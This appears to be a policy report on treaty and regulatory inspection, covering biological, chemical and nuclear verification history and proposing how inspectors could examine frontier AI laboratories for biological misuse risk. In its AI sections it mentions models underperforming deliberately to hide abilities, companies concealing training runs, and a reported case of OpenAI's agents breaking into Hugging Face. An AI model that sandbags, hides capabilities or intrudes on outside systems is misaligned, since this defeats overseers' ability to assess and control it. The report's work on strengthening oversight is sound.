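The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. Nearly 190 countries have joined it, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union opposed inspections on its territory, and American officials thought biological weapons had too little military value to justify a long dispute over inspections. President Richard Nixon had already ended the American programme in 1969.

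The ban is also hard to check because it depends on purpose. Countries may keep dangerous pathogens for peaceful uses, such as making vaccines, as long as the types and quantities suit those uses. The same tank of bacteria could be legal or illegal depending on its owner's plans. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, but any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Russia made the only such complaint, about laboratories in Ukraine, in 2022, and the council rejected its proposal for an inquiry.

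Between 1995 and 2001, negotiators in Geneva tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. Their draft protocol would have required countries to declare certain sites, including vaccine plants and high-containment laboratories. Inspectors would have briefly visited a random selection of these sites, with advance notice. A country could also have requested an investigation of a suspected violation.

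In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol, and the talks collapsed. The chief American negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that the protocol would not catch cheats and would endanger military and commercial secrets. A government could hide a weapons programme in a building it had not declared, while honest companies had to accept visits. The American drug industry had lobbied against routine visits for years. A company may spend a decade developing a strain of microbe and learning how to grow it, and a competitor could learn a lot from a sample or from the settings on a machine.

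Supporters replied that the host would decide how much inspectors saw on routine visits. British officials had also concluded from practice inspections at commercial sites that companies could protect their secrets. This was a better answer to the industry's objection than to Mahley's other one, since a host with advance notice and control over access could also hide a violation. He was probably right that the visits could not prove a country innocent. But they could still have been useful, because when a government declares a false purpose for a site, as Iraq did in the 1990s, investigators can later disprove it.

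### The Soviet sites, 1991

The Soviet Union broke the convention on a huge scale. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that also made drugs and vaccines. Western governments had been suspicious since 1979, when an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. They learned the size of the programme only in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain.

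In January 1991, British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites. Their hosts had removed equipment, rehearsed the staff and filled the schedule with speeches and long meals. At Obolensk, south of Moscow, the visitors entered a test chamber where the lights did not work. When one of them switched on a torch, the hosts tried to take it from him. He saw marks on the steel walls that looked like explosion damage, which the hosts blamed on careless workmen. At the Vector institute in Siberia, an employee told the British inspector David Kelly that the staff were working with smallpox, but the employee's superiors quickly denied it.

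The visitors knew which institutes to ask for largely because of Pasechnik. They left convinced that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons programme, but they had seen no weapons and could not prove it. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the programme in 1992. That year Ken Alibek, the Biopreparat deputy who had helped organise the deception, moved to the United States and described the programme in detail.

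Alibek also joined a return visit to American sites in December 1991. He later wrote that he saw no sign of an active weapons programme, but that officials in Moscow wanted the delegation to report that there was one. Inspectors therefore need to be independent of the government that employs them as well as of the people they inspect.

### Iraq's growth media

The UN gave its inspectors much greater powers in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) could go anywhere, take samples and copy documents, and economic sanctions would continue until Iraq complied. UNSCOM still needed four years to expose Iraq's biological weapons programme.

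Inspectors visited Al Hakam, Iraq's main biological weapons production site, as early as September 1991. Iraq told them that the plant made animal feed. It was in the desert and had heavy security, which seemed excessive for a feed plant, but its tanks could have been used to make feed, and the inspectors had no proof that Iraq was lying.

Import records provided the first strong evidence of Iraq's biological weapons programme. In early 1995 UNSCOM learned from foreign suppliers that in 1988 alone Iraq had bought about 39 tonnes of growth media, the nutrients in which laboratories grow bacteria. Iraq said its hospitals needed the media to diagnose patients, but those hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year. The media had arrived in large drums, although hospitals normally buy small packs because the media spoil once opened. UNSCOM could not account for about 17 tonnes. In interviews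 with its inspectors, Iraqi officials and scientists gave explanations for the purchases that did not fit the records.

On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted making anthrax and botulinum toxin at Al Hakam, but denied putting them into weapons. In August Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq's government did not know what he would reveal, so it admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents. It also led inspectors to more than half a million pages of documents at a chicken farm, and blamed Kamel for hiding them.

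Defectors can also lie. An Iraqi known as Curveball told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological weapons in trucks, and in February 2003 Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, repeated the story to the Security Council. Days later, UN inspectors went to a site that Curveball had described and found a solid wall where he had said the trucks drove through. The United States and its allies invaded in March anyway, and found no such trucks. Curveball later admitted that he had invented the story. A visit was enough to disprove his specific claim about the building's doors, though the visit to Al Hakam had not shown what Iraq intended to do with that plant.

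### Managed access

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, does have inspectors, and its negotiators faced the same worry about trade secrets. They addressed it with managed access, a set of rules that lets inspectors check a specific point while unrelated secrets stay hidden.

The most detailed rules are for challenge inspections, in which one country asks for an inspection of any site in another. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can ask inspectors to choose a sample of rooms at random instead of entering them all, or let only some of the inspectors into the most sensitive areas. It can also limit chemical tests to checking whether a listed chemical is present. A host that restricts access must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concern in some other way, such as opening a covered tank enough to show that the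 tank lacks a certain part, or providing purchase records.

No country has ever requested a challenge inspection, so governments have tested these rules only in exercises. Inspectors have used milder versions on thousands of routine visits to chemical plants. Their portable chemical analyser has a "blinded" mode, which compares a sample with a library of relevant chemicals and reports only the matches. Inspectors can therefore check for banned substances without learning the company's recipe.

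The method works well for chemical weapons because a nerve agent in a pesticide factory is hard to explain away, but staff in a vaccine laboratory may need anthrax for their work. Biological inspectors therefore have to ask broader questions about purpose, which makes it harder to decide what the host may hide from view.

The rules for challenge inspections also give a dishonest host plenty of time to hide evidence, because inspectors may have to wait 108 hours after arriving in the country before they can enter the site. They can watch the exits while they wait, which helps if the evidence is large equipment such as a steel tank but would not stop anyone from deleting files.

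### New talks on verification

In 2022 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group to strengthen the treaty, and verification was again on the agenda. The members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. The group was supposed to finish by the end of 2025, but the members had not agreed on a verification system by then. The next full review of the convention is due by 2027.

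In September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by developing an AI verification system that every country could trust. He did not explain what data the system would use or who would control it. The proposal was still a notable change from the American position in 2001 that nobody could verify the convention effectively.

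Software might be good at comparing governments' declarations with trade records, scientific papers and satellite images. It should find anomalies such as an import of 39 tonnes of growth media, but it would need access to suppliers' records, and inspectors would still have to visit the site and question the staff. Countries would also have to trust the software's designers, who could make it overlook violations by their own side.

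### What carries over to AI laboratories

Innocent and dangerous work can also look alike at a frontier AI laboratory. Employees who spend a week asking a model without safeguards about viruses may be running the safety tests that a regulator wants. An inspector has to find out who ordered the work, who received the results and whether the amount of work fits the explanation, as UNSCOM did with growth media.

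Model weights, like pathogen samples, are small enough to carry out of a laboratory. A thief could copy the weights onto a few small drives and leave the original file in place, so an inspector who counts the official copies could miss the theft, just as one who counts vials could. Records of who opened or transferred the file are more useful than a count.

The most valuable records may be held outside the company being inspected. UNSCOM made progress when it obtained documents that Iraq could not alter. The equivalents for an AI company include cloud providers' bills, contracts with the biologists who write test questions, and outside testers' files. If a company says it never tested a model on virology but has paid three virologists to assess that model, an inspector can ask about the discrepancy.

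Inspectors should question employees without their managers present, because employees may know about problems that nobody wrote down. The Vector employee's remark about smallpox was useful partly because he made it before his superiors could stop him. A single informant is not enough, as Curveball showed, so inspectors should also look for a document, a log or a physical detail that could prove the informant wrong.

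AI companies are more likely to resemble Dugway than Iraq. The most common problem will probably be a test that staff trust but that does not work. An inspector who only confirms that the company followed its own testing plan would repeat the mistake made at Dugway, so inspectors need to run their own tests. This is easier in one respect than checking anthrax, because inspectors can test a model thousands of times without using it up. The Army's investigators pointed out that the only way to be certain a batch of anthrax contains no live spores is to test all of it, which leaves nothing to use.

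## How nuclear materials and power plants are inspected

Nuclear inspectors have an advantage over people who inspect pathogen laboratories because they can measure what they are looking for. Bacteria multiply, but a store with 8 kg of plutonium will still have 8 kg next year unless somebody adds or removes some. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) bases its inspections on this fact. Countries that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons promise not to make any, and they let the agency check that their nuclear material stays in peaceful use, under a system called IAEA safeguards.

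### From declaration to evaluation

A country starts by declaring all its nuclear material. It also gives the agency the design of each nuclear plant, and inspectors compare the design with the building. After that, the country reports any changes in its stock within 30 days of the end of the month.

The operator of each plant keeps accounts, much as a shop does. At every stocktaking it works out the difference between what the accounts show and what is there:

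material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

The gap between the recorded stock and the stock found at a stocktaking should be zero in a store of sealed fuel rods, but it rarely is in a plant that handles powders and liquids, because measurements are imperfect and material sticks to the inside of pipes. The IAEA's 2022 glossary gives an expected error of 1% (one standard deviation) for plutonium at a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel. If the plant handles 800 kg between stocktakings, that error is 8 kg, which could be enough for a bomb. An alarm set at three times the expected error, a common choice, would not go off for any gap smaller than 24 kg.

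Real gaps can be much larger. In January 2003 Japan said that its Tokai plant was short 206 kg of plutonium after 25 years of operation, about 3% of the plutonium it had handled. Japan later attributed most of the gap to waste and measurement errors.

Between visits, the agency relies on seals and cameras. A seal shows that someone has opened a container, but doesn't stop them from doing so. Some seals are loops of wire with unique markings, while others send light through an optical fibre and record each time the loop opens. Inspectors also have to examine the container, since a thief could cut through the back and leave the seal intact. A broken seal does not prove theft, so inspectors measure the contents again when they find one.

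The agency normally gives at least 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection at a plant with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week's notice elsewhere. It can make some visits without notice. A country might try to hide a loss by borrowing material from another plant, so inspectors sometimes visit several plants at once. At fuel factories, operators can send their latest figures to a secure electronic mailbox before they know whether an inspection is coming, so they can't adjust the figures to match what the inspectors will see.

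Finally, a team in Vienna compares each country's reports and inspection results with satellite images, trade records, scientific papers and information from other governments. The agency draws a conclusion about each country every year, but does not claim that these conclusions are certain.

### How much material, and how quickly

The agency plans its work around the significant quantity, roughly the amount of material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kg of uranium-235, the form of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction. Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, and highly enriched uranium is at least 20%.

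The agency also sets a target for how soon it should notice a loss, based on how long a country would need to turn the material into metal parts for a bomb. The targets below come from the IAEA's 2001 glossary.

| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated time to make metal parts | Target for detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, not in used fuel | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal; 1–3 weeks from other forms | One month |
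| The same materials in used reactor fuel | The same | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

For metal, the target time for detecting a diversion is longer than the time a country would need to make the metal into bomb parts. A country that removed plutonium metal the day after an inspection could finish the parts before inspectors returned a month later, though it would still have to assemble the bomb.

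Critics have also argued that the significant quantities are too high. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained about 6 kg of plutonium, and in the 1990s the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued that a technically advanced country would need much less. The agency replies that its figures allow for material lost in manufacturing. Under the agency's sampling rule, lower figures would also mean more inspection.

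### How many containers to check

Inspectors have limited time, so they usually check a random sample of what a country has declared, as Avenhaus and Canty (2009) explain in *Attributes Sampling*. The IAEA uses a short formula to decide the sample size.

Suppose a store has N containers and someone has emptied D of them. Inspectors pick n containers at random. Each emptied container has a chance of n/N of being in the sample, so its chance of escaping is 1 − n/N. The chance that all D escape is approximately

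(1 − n/N)^D

The agency decides how large a chance of missing them all it will accept, and uses the Greek letter β for that number. Setting the expression equal to β and solving for n gives

n = N(1 − β^(1/D))

Inspectors round the answer up to the next whole number.

In a store of 100 drums with 1.6 kg of plutonium in each, someone who wants 8 kg must empty five drums, so D is 5. If the agency wants a 90% chance of detection, β is 0.1. The fifth root of 0.1 is about 0.631, and 100 × (1 − 0.631) is 36.9, so inspectors must check 37 drums.

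The agency also uses detection levels of 50% and 20%, which would require checking 13 and five drums respectively. If it halved the significant quantity to 4 kg, a thief would need only three drums, and inspectors would have to check 54 to keep the 90% chance of detection. They would have to check 90 to have a 90% chance of finding a single empty drum.

The formula is an approximation, as Krieger and Burr of the IAEA discuss in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*. It treats the emptied drums' chances of being left out of the sample as independent, but each one left out makes the others slightly more likely to be included. The difference is small here. The exact chance of detection is 90.7% with 37 drums and 89.9% with 36, so 37 is the right sample size.

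A bigger problem is that the formula requires every container to hold the same amount, which is seldom quite true, as Jaech and Donoho (1989) note in *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous*. If four of the 100 drums held 2 kg each, a thief could get 8 kg by emptying those four. A sample of 37 would detect the theft only about 85% of the time.

A thief could also take a tenth of the plutonium from each of 50 drums. Inspectors would need to pick only five drums to have a 90% chance of including one with plutonium missing, but they would have to measure it accurately enough to notice the loss. The agency therefore divides its samples between quick checks that would reveal an empty container and slower, more accurate measurements.

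All of this applies only to containers that the country has declared. A sample of any size will miss a drum in a building that the inspectors don't know about.

### Iraq's undeclared buildings

In the 1980s, IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's Tuwaitha nuclear research centre about twice a year, measured the declared reactor fuel and correctly found that none was missing. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were secretly working on uranium enrichment, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha that the inspectors had no routine right to enter. They were also building a large enrichment plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad.

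The agency learned the scale of this work only after the 1991 Gulf War, when its inspectors had the same wide powers as UNSCOM's. That June, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots as an IAEA team photographed trucks carrying away enrichment equipment. In September, inspectors in Baghdad found documents about the weapons programme and refused to give them back, so Iraqi guards held the inspectors in a car park for four days.

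Iraq later admitted that it had also planned to use the declared fuel. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it started a crash programme to extract the enriched uranium from that fuel and make a bomb. Inspectors counted the fuel in November 1990 and found nothing missing, because Iraq had not yet begun the extraction. Inspectors visited only about every six months, so Iraq might have made a lot of progress before anyone noticed.

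The agency already had the right to request a special inspection if a country's information was inadequate, but before 1991 it had never used this right to look for undeclared work. In 1997 its board approved the Additional Protocol, a model for a further agreement that each country can choose to sign. A country that does so must declare much more, including:

- research on making or processing nuclear fuel, even if it involves no nuclear material
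- every building on a nuclear site
- factories that make certain nuclear equipment, and exports of that equipment.

Inspectors can visit such places with 24 hours' notice, or with two hours' notice or less if they are already inspecting the same site. They can also wipe surfaces with clean cotton cloths and send the cloths to a laboratory, which can identify uranium particles a thousandth of a millimetre across. As under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host can ask for managed access.

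By the end of 2024, 137 of the 182 countries with full IAEA safeguards agreements had the Additional Protocol in force, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The agency concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of them. For 61 others, it could conclude this only about the material they had declared. Countries can also stop cooperating, as Iran did in February 2021 after five years of applying the protocol provisionally.

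### North Korea's false declaration

North Korea lied about nuclear material that inspectors could reach, and the inspectors caught the lie within months. In May 1992 it declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from used fuel in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors then took waste samples and surface wipes at its reprocessing plant in Yongbyon.

Plutonium from a reactor includes some plutonium-241, half of which turns into another element, americium, in about 14 years. Reprocessing the fuel separates the plutonium from the americium, which then starts to build up again. A laboratory can therefore measure the americium in a sample to estimate when the plutonium was last separated. The samples from Yongbyon suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium several times over about three years. The waste also did not match the plutonium that North Korea had shown the inspectors,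 which suggested that the country had more.

American satellite photographs showed two places nearby that looked like hidden waste stores, and in February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection of both. North Korea refused, and a month later it announced it would leave the treaty. In 1994 it unloaded its reactor in a way that destroyed much of the evidence of how much plutonium it had made. It tested its first nuclear bomb in 2006. The inspectors had shown that the declaration was false, but they could not force North Korea to let them into the two sites to find out how much plutonium was missing.

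### Inspectors who work inside the plant

A national regulator has more control over a power company than the IAEA has over a country. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses nuclear power plants and can order them to shut down. It also stations its own staff, called resident inspectors, inside the plants, normally at least two at each site. The NRC began doing this in the late 1970s and expanded the programme after the Three Mile Island accident.

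The company must give the inspectors an office free of charge. After identity and safety checks, they have the same immediate access as regular employees. Staff may not warn one another that an inspector is coming, unless the inspector asks them to. Resident inspectors can read records, watch work and question staff, but they do not operate the plant. If they see a danger that the company will not deal with, the NRC can issue an order or a fine.

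A resident inspector's day often starts in the control room, with the overnight logs and any alarms. The inspector may then sit in on the meeting where managers decide which repairs are most urgent, and choose a job to watch, such as the test of an emergency pump. Residents also walk through the plant to check, for example, that valves are in the right position. They do some of this work at night and on weekends. Specialists from regional offices visit to inspect areas such as radiation protection and security.

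Inspectors who spend years in the same plant may start to share its managers' assumptions. To reduce this risk, the NRC limits their stay at one site, usually to seven years, and bars them from owning shares in the companies they regulate.

### The hole at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio were repairing a nozzle in the lid of the reactor vessel when they found a hole about the size of a football. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a crack in the nozzle and eaten through about 15 cm of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than a centimetre thick was holding back the high-pressure water inside. The corrosion had probably been growing for at least four years, and resident inspectors had been at the plant throughout.

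The lid was hard to see under its insulation, and the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, had repeatedly postponed cutting larger openings for inspection. During refuelling, staff left old deposits of boric acid on the lid because they thought the deposits came from harmless leaks higher up. From 1999, rust clogged the filters of the plant's air monitors so quickly that staff had to change them every few days instead of about once a month. Boric acid also kept coating the air coolers.

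The resident inspectors knew about the filters and coolers, but did not recognise them as signs that the lid was corroding. Their instructions did not tell them to check the lid for boric acid damage, and the NRC considered Davis-Besse a well-run plant, which gave them less reason to look closely. They could have asked to see the lid during any refuelling.

The NRC had another chance in 2001, after other plants found cracks in similar nozzles. It asked the most vulnerable plants to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until a planned shutdown at the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant, but then agreed to let it run until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general later found that concern about the company's costs had strongly influenced that decision. The NRC's chairman disputed the finding.

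The NRC had also relied on false information. In letters arguing for the delay, FirstEnergy exaggerated how thoroughly it had inspected the lid in earlier years. The company paid a $5.45 million fine to the NRC and, in 2006, $28 million to avoid prosecution. Juries convicted two former employees of misleading the regulator. If an NRC inspector had compared the letters with the plant's photographs and videos of the lid, the agency might have discovered the problem before it agreed to the delay.

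### Fake companies that got licences

The NRC and most states also license businesses that use smaller amounts of radioactive material, for instance in construction gauges. Terrorists could put some of this material in a dirty bomb, which uses ordinary explosives to scatter it. GAO has tested the licensing system several times by posing as a customer.

For a 2007 report, GAO's investigators set up two fake companies that had little more than post-office boxes. One applied to the NRC, which issued a licence within 28 days without visiting or meeting anyone. The investigators altered the licence to remove its quantity limit, and two suppliers agreed to sell them dozens of gauges. The other company applied to Maryland. Officials there said they would need to visit its premises, so the investigators withdrew the application.

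By the next test, which GAO reported in 2016, regulators were visiting applicants' premises. The investigators rented empty premises for three fake companies. Regulators turned two of the companies down, but an official in one state accepted the third's promise to hire staff and install security equipment later. The investigators then used the licence to arrange purchases from two suppliers that in total exceeded its limit. In 2022 GAO reported that it had used forged licences to order material from two suppliers. Both shipped the material, and the investigators refused the deliveries. Suppliers had to confirm a licence with the regulator only for larger amounts, and GAO had already told the NRC to close this gap.

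GAO learned more by applying to the NRC as a fake company in 2007 than it could have learned from the NRC's files. The file on that application would have shown a completed form and a licence issued on time. A similar test could show whether an AI company that vets biologists before giving them access to a model with fewer safeguards would approve a fake research institute.

### Scarce, measurable and hard to copy

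IAEA safeguards work as well as they do because plutonium and highly enriched uranium are scarce, take large, specialised plants to make, and can be weighed and counted. A thief who takes 8 kg leaves the store 8 kg short and cannot multiply the stolen material.

Model weights differ from nuclear material in the ways that matter most. A thief can copy them without removing anything, and their file size, though easy to measure, does not show how much the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

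Belfield (2024) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that governments could monitor the chips used to train AI models much as they monitor nuclear material, because the chips are scarce, physical and expensive. Many steps in their production depend on one to three companies, whereas each type of dual-use equipment on the main nuclear export list has six to 59 manufacturers. Ansari (2026) agrees in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that computing power is easier to detect, restrict and measure than data, algorithms or trained models, but finds that the tools a treaty would need most, such as tamper-resistant meters inside the chips, are the least developed.

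Counting chips could help a government discover that a company was training a large new model. It would be much less useful against biological misuse, because running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it.

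## Carrying out an inspection at an AI laboratory

To find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, inspectors have to examine the model, the company's records and what its staff know. No government agency appears to have done this at a frontier AI laboratory under a legal right of entry. Inspectors could base most of the steps on pathogen and nuclear inspections. AI companies have started to let invited outsiders in, and the terms they set show where they would resist an official inspection.

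### What each kind of access can reveal

| Access | What inspectors can do | What they can learn | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to the public product | Use it as a customer would | Whether the model safeguards hold on that day | What the weights could do without them; internal models |
| Questions to a version without safeguards | Run tests without refusals or filters | What the model can do for a skilled user | Abilities that appear only after further training; deliberate underperformance |
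| Internal records | Read test results, logs, messages and minutes | Whether the company did what it said, and what its leaders knew | Anything nobody wrote down |
| Weights | Study the model's inner workings, or retrain a copy on the company's computers | Hidden abilities; signs of deliberate underperformance | Who has used the model, and what for |

Access to the weights is technically the deepest of these, but it mainly helps inspectors learn what the model can do with its safeguards off, which is one of six questions an overseer needs answered. Inspectors can learn a lot about a second question, how well the safeguards hold, from an ordinary customer account. The other four are who has access, how secure the weights are, what misuse the company has seen and what its leaders decided. Inspectors can answer those only by examining records and questioning people.

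### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much confidence an examination deserves. It proposes them for private auditors, but they suit officials equally well.

| Level | Access and duration | Can detect | Can miss | Rough cost | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Questions to several versions, with filters on or off, and a few documents; weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in the paperwork | Any intentional concealment | $300,000–$600,000 | Yes |
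| AAL-2, moderate | Also samples of logs, decision and incident records, and interviews across the company; months | Sloppiness; cherry-picked test results | Problems outside the sample; secret training; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | By mid-2026, with preparation |
| AAL-3, high | All models, relevant staff and safety messages, with continuous monitoring; years | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year | Not yet; perhaps early 2027 |
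| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records on all computers, several independent teams and unannounced visits; continuous | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Not yet; perhaps late 2027 |

The costs are loose estimates. The dates are guesses from January 2026, and those for AAL-3 and AAL-4 are based on the assumption that heavy investment would begin soon. Several contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies, which gives them an interest in promoting the idea. To their credit, they say the top two levels are not yet achievable.

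At AAL-2, auditors assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. An inspectorate with the right to enter unannounced would have one feature of AAL-4, but it would still read logs that the company could have altered. A well-run official inspection today would therefore provide roughly AAL-2 confidence.

### Who has been inside so far

Ansari notes that Britain's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers, not under a statute. Its American counterpart, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also depends on the companies' consent. Their work can still be useful. In September 2025 OpenAI said that the British institute had tested its biological safeguards and sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. But neither institute can insist on seeing a particular model, log or employee.

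In August 2026 METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, went further inside OpenAI to investigate how the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that two METR researchers and one from another non-profit initially had two days on site, and that later visits brought the total to six days. The researchers had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they admitted had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

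In September Dario Amodei promised to embed independent evaluators at Anthropic with employee-level access, and Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) confirms that METR had started by 15 October. Six METR staff have company hardware, office space and internal tools, and can publish without prior approval, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic can remove only a few kinds of information from what they publish, such as customer data, legal advice and some details of model design.

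METR has the best terms of three tiers, and SecureBio, the evaluator that specialises in biology, is on the lowest. SecureBio conducts narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish them, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic also chose the consulting firm Accenture, which it will pay directly and with which it already runs a joint business group, Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports. Other evaluators have objected to such commercial ties in an open letter.

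In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Transluce, METR and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. Apollo will send six people for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay. OpenAI presents this as the start of the assessments, but Apollo gave no starting date, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

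The OpenAI terms are narrower than Altman's promise. Apollo may examine only agreed claims, models and periods, and OpenAI can withhold information for security or intellectual property reasons, but not because it is unflattering. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but concludes that it does not meet the promise. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. All four assessments mainly concern whether models behave as their developers intend, and none is about biological misuse.

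### The team and its secrets

An inspectorate can station people permanently at a company, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at power plants, or send visiting teams. Resident inspectors learn where the company keeps things and hear about problems early, but they may come to share its assumptions. Visitors are less likely to do so, but they need about a week to find the right database. Stationing two residents at each large developer and sending specialists for particular checks would combine the advantages at a moderate cost.

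Six people may be too few even for a pilot. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that METR's team will spend most of its time keeping up with Anthropic's paperwork. His company is in the assessment business, but METR's experience at OpenAI supports his argument.

The visiting team needs virologists, engineers who can run models, a security specialist and someone trained to interview witnesses. Governments already employ some of these people. Asad Ramzanali of Vanderbilt University pointed to the biologists and weapons experts in the national laboratories when he argued for government testing at a Senate hearing, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It's Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*. Governments are less likely to have engineers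 who know how frontier models work, and AI companies pay such engineers far more than a government can. Inspectors should own no shares in the companies they inspect and should have to wait before taking a job at one.

Security clearances can take many months, so the agency should require them only for people who will see the most dangerous results or classified intelligence. An engineer who checks access logs, for example, doesn't need to see the model's answers to a virologist's questions.

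Dangerous results should stay on computers without an internet connection, with a record of everyone who opens them. The agency keeps one full copy in secure government storage, and everyone else gets only scores and conclusions. Inspectors can protect trade secrets by using managed access, as chemical weapons inspectors do.

An inspection has to protect the secrets of both the company and the inspectors. If the company sees the inspectors' test questions, it can train the next model to handle them. Brundage and colleagues recommend secure environments in which auditors cannot copy the model and the company cannot watch the tests. Anthropic and the British institute have tried one such system, but only on small models that customers do not use.

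### 1. Get a declaration

Inspectors start with the company's declaration, which should cover:

- every model and version, including unreleased ones and those still in training
- the results of all biology tests, including abandoned ones
- the safeguard settings of each product
- every customer and employee who may use a model with fewer safeguards
- attempts at misuse, thefts and other incidents
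- who approved each release.

Together these are the company's own answers to the six questions. A senior executive should sign them, so that someone is responsible if any answer is false.

The agency must decide how many documents to demand. Asking for every document makes it harder for the company to hide one, but would give the inspectors more than they could read. A short form is manageable but lets the company decide what is important. The best compromise is probably a complete index of the documents, with the main test reports attached and a right to demand the rest.

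Inspectors can then compare the list of models with outside records. Cloud providers already record which chips a customer uses and for how long, for billing. These records do not cover a company's own data centres, where inspectors would need electricity and purchase records instead. As of April 2026, Ansari found no independent technical system in the EU, Britain or the United States for confirming that companies had disclosed all the relevant training runs.

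A declaration that lists no abandoned tests, failed safeguards or incidents should worry the agency more than one that lists several, because the company has either left them out or does not record them.

### 2. Choose what to check

Inspectors can examine all of a company's leading models because there are few of them, but they have to sample longer lists, such as the organisations approved to use a model with fewer biology safeguards. Suppose a company has approved 400 organisations and should have refused 20 of them. By the IAEA's formula, inspectors who pick 44 of the 400 files at random have about a 90% chance of finding at least one of the 20.

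A random sample is fair and hard for the company to predict, but it is a poor way to find a single dangerous customer. If only one of the 400 approvals was wrong, inspectors would have to read 360 files to have the same 90% chance of finding it. They should therefore also pick some files because of warning signs, such as an organisation having no published research or the company having approved it in an hour.

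For tests and policies, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors try to prove or disprove the developer's safety claims. This produces clear results, but a company that writes its own claims can avoid awkward subjects. Inspectors should add claims of their own, for example that no employee can use a model with its safeguards off without a recorded approval. They should also leave part of the visit unplanned to follow up on what they find.

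If staff have a tidy folder ready for each file that inspectors picked "at random", somebody has probably leaked the list.

### 3. Preserve the records

The agency should send the order to preserve records with the request for the declaration, because from then on the company knows that inspectors are coming. Advance notice of the visit gives the company time to gather documents and make the right people available, which suits a routine inspection. A surprise visit is better if the agency suspects someone might destroy evidence.

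On arrival, inspectors copy the test results, access logs, account records and messages they have chosen. They leave the model's weights in place and record the file's fingerprint, a short code calculated from its contents that changes if anyone alters them. They can use the fingerprint later to confirm that the model they test is the one the company declared. Copies of customers' conversations should stay sealed until inspectors have a specific reason to read them.

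On the first morning, inspectors should also check that automatic deletion is off. If a log has a gap just before a release or after an incident, this check came too late, and interviewers should ask who controlled the log at the time.

### 4. Interview staff apart from managers

Staff are the best source on what the company's leaders knew and decided, and often on misuse that was never formally reported. Inspectors can let the company propose people to interview, which saves time, or choose from a full staff list, which makes it harder for the company to exclude critics. They need the power to choose even if they often accept the company's suggestions.

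OpenAI's embedded assessors do not have unrestricted access to its employees. If employees outside an approved list contact Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR, which produced the report, that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to more people.

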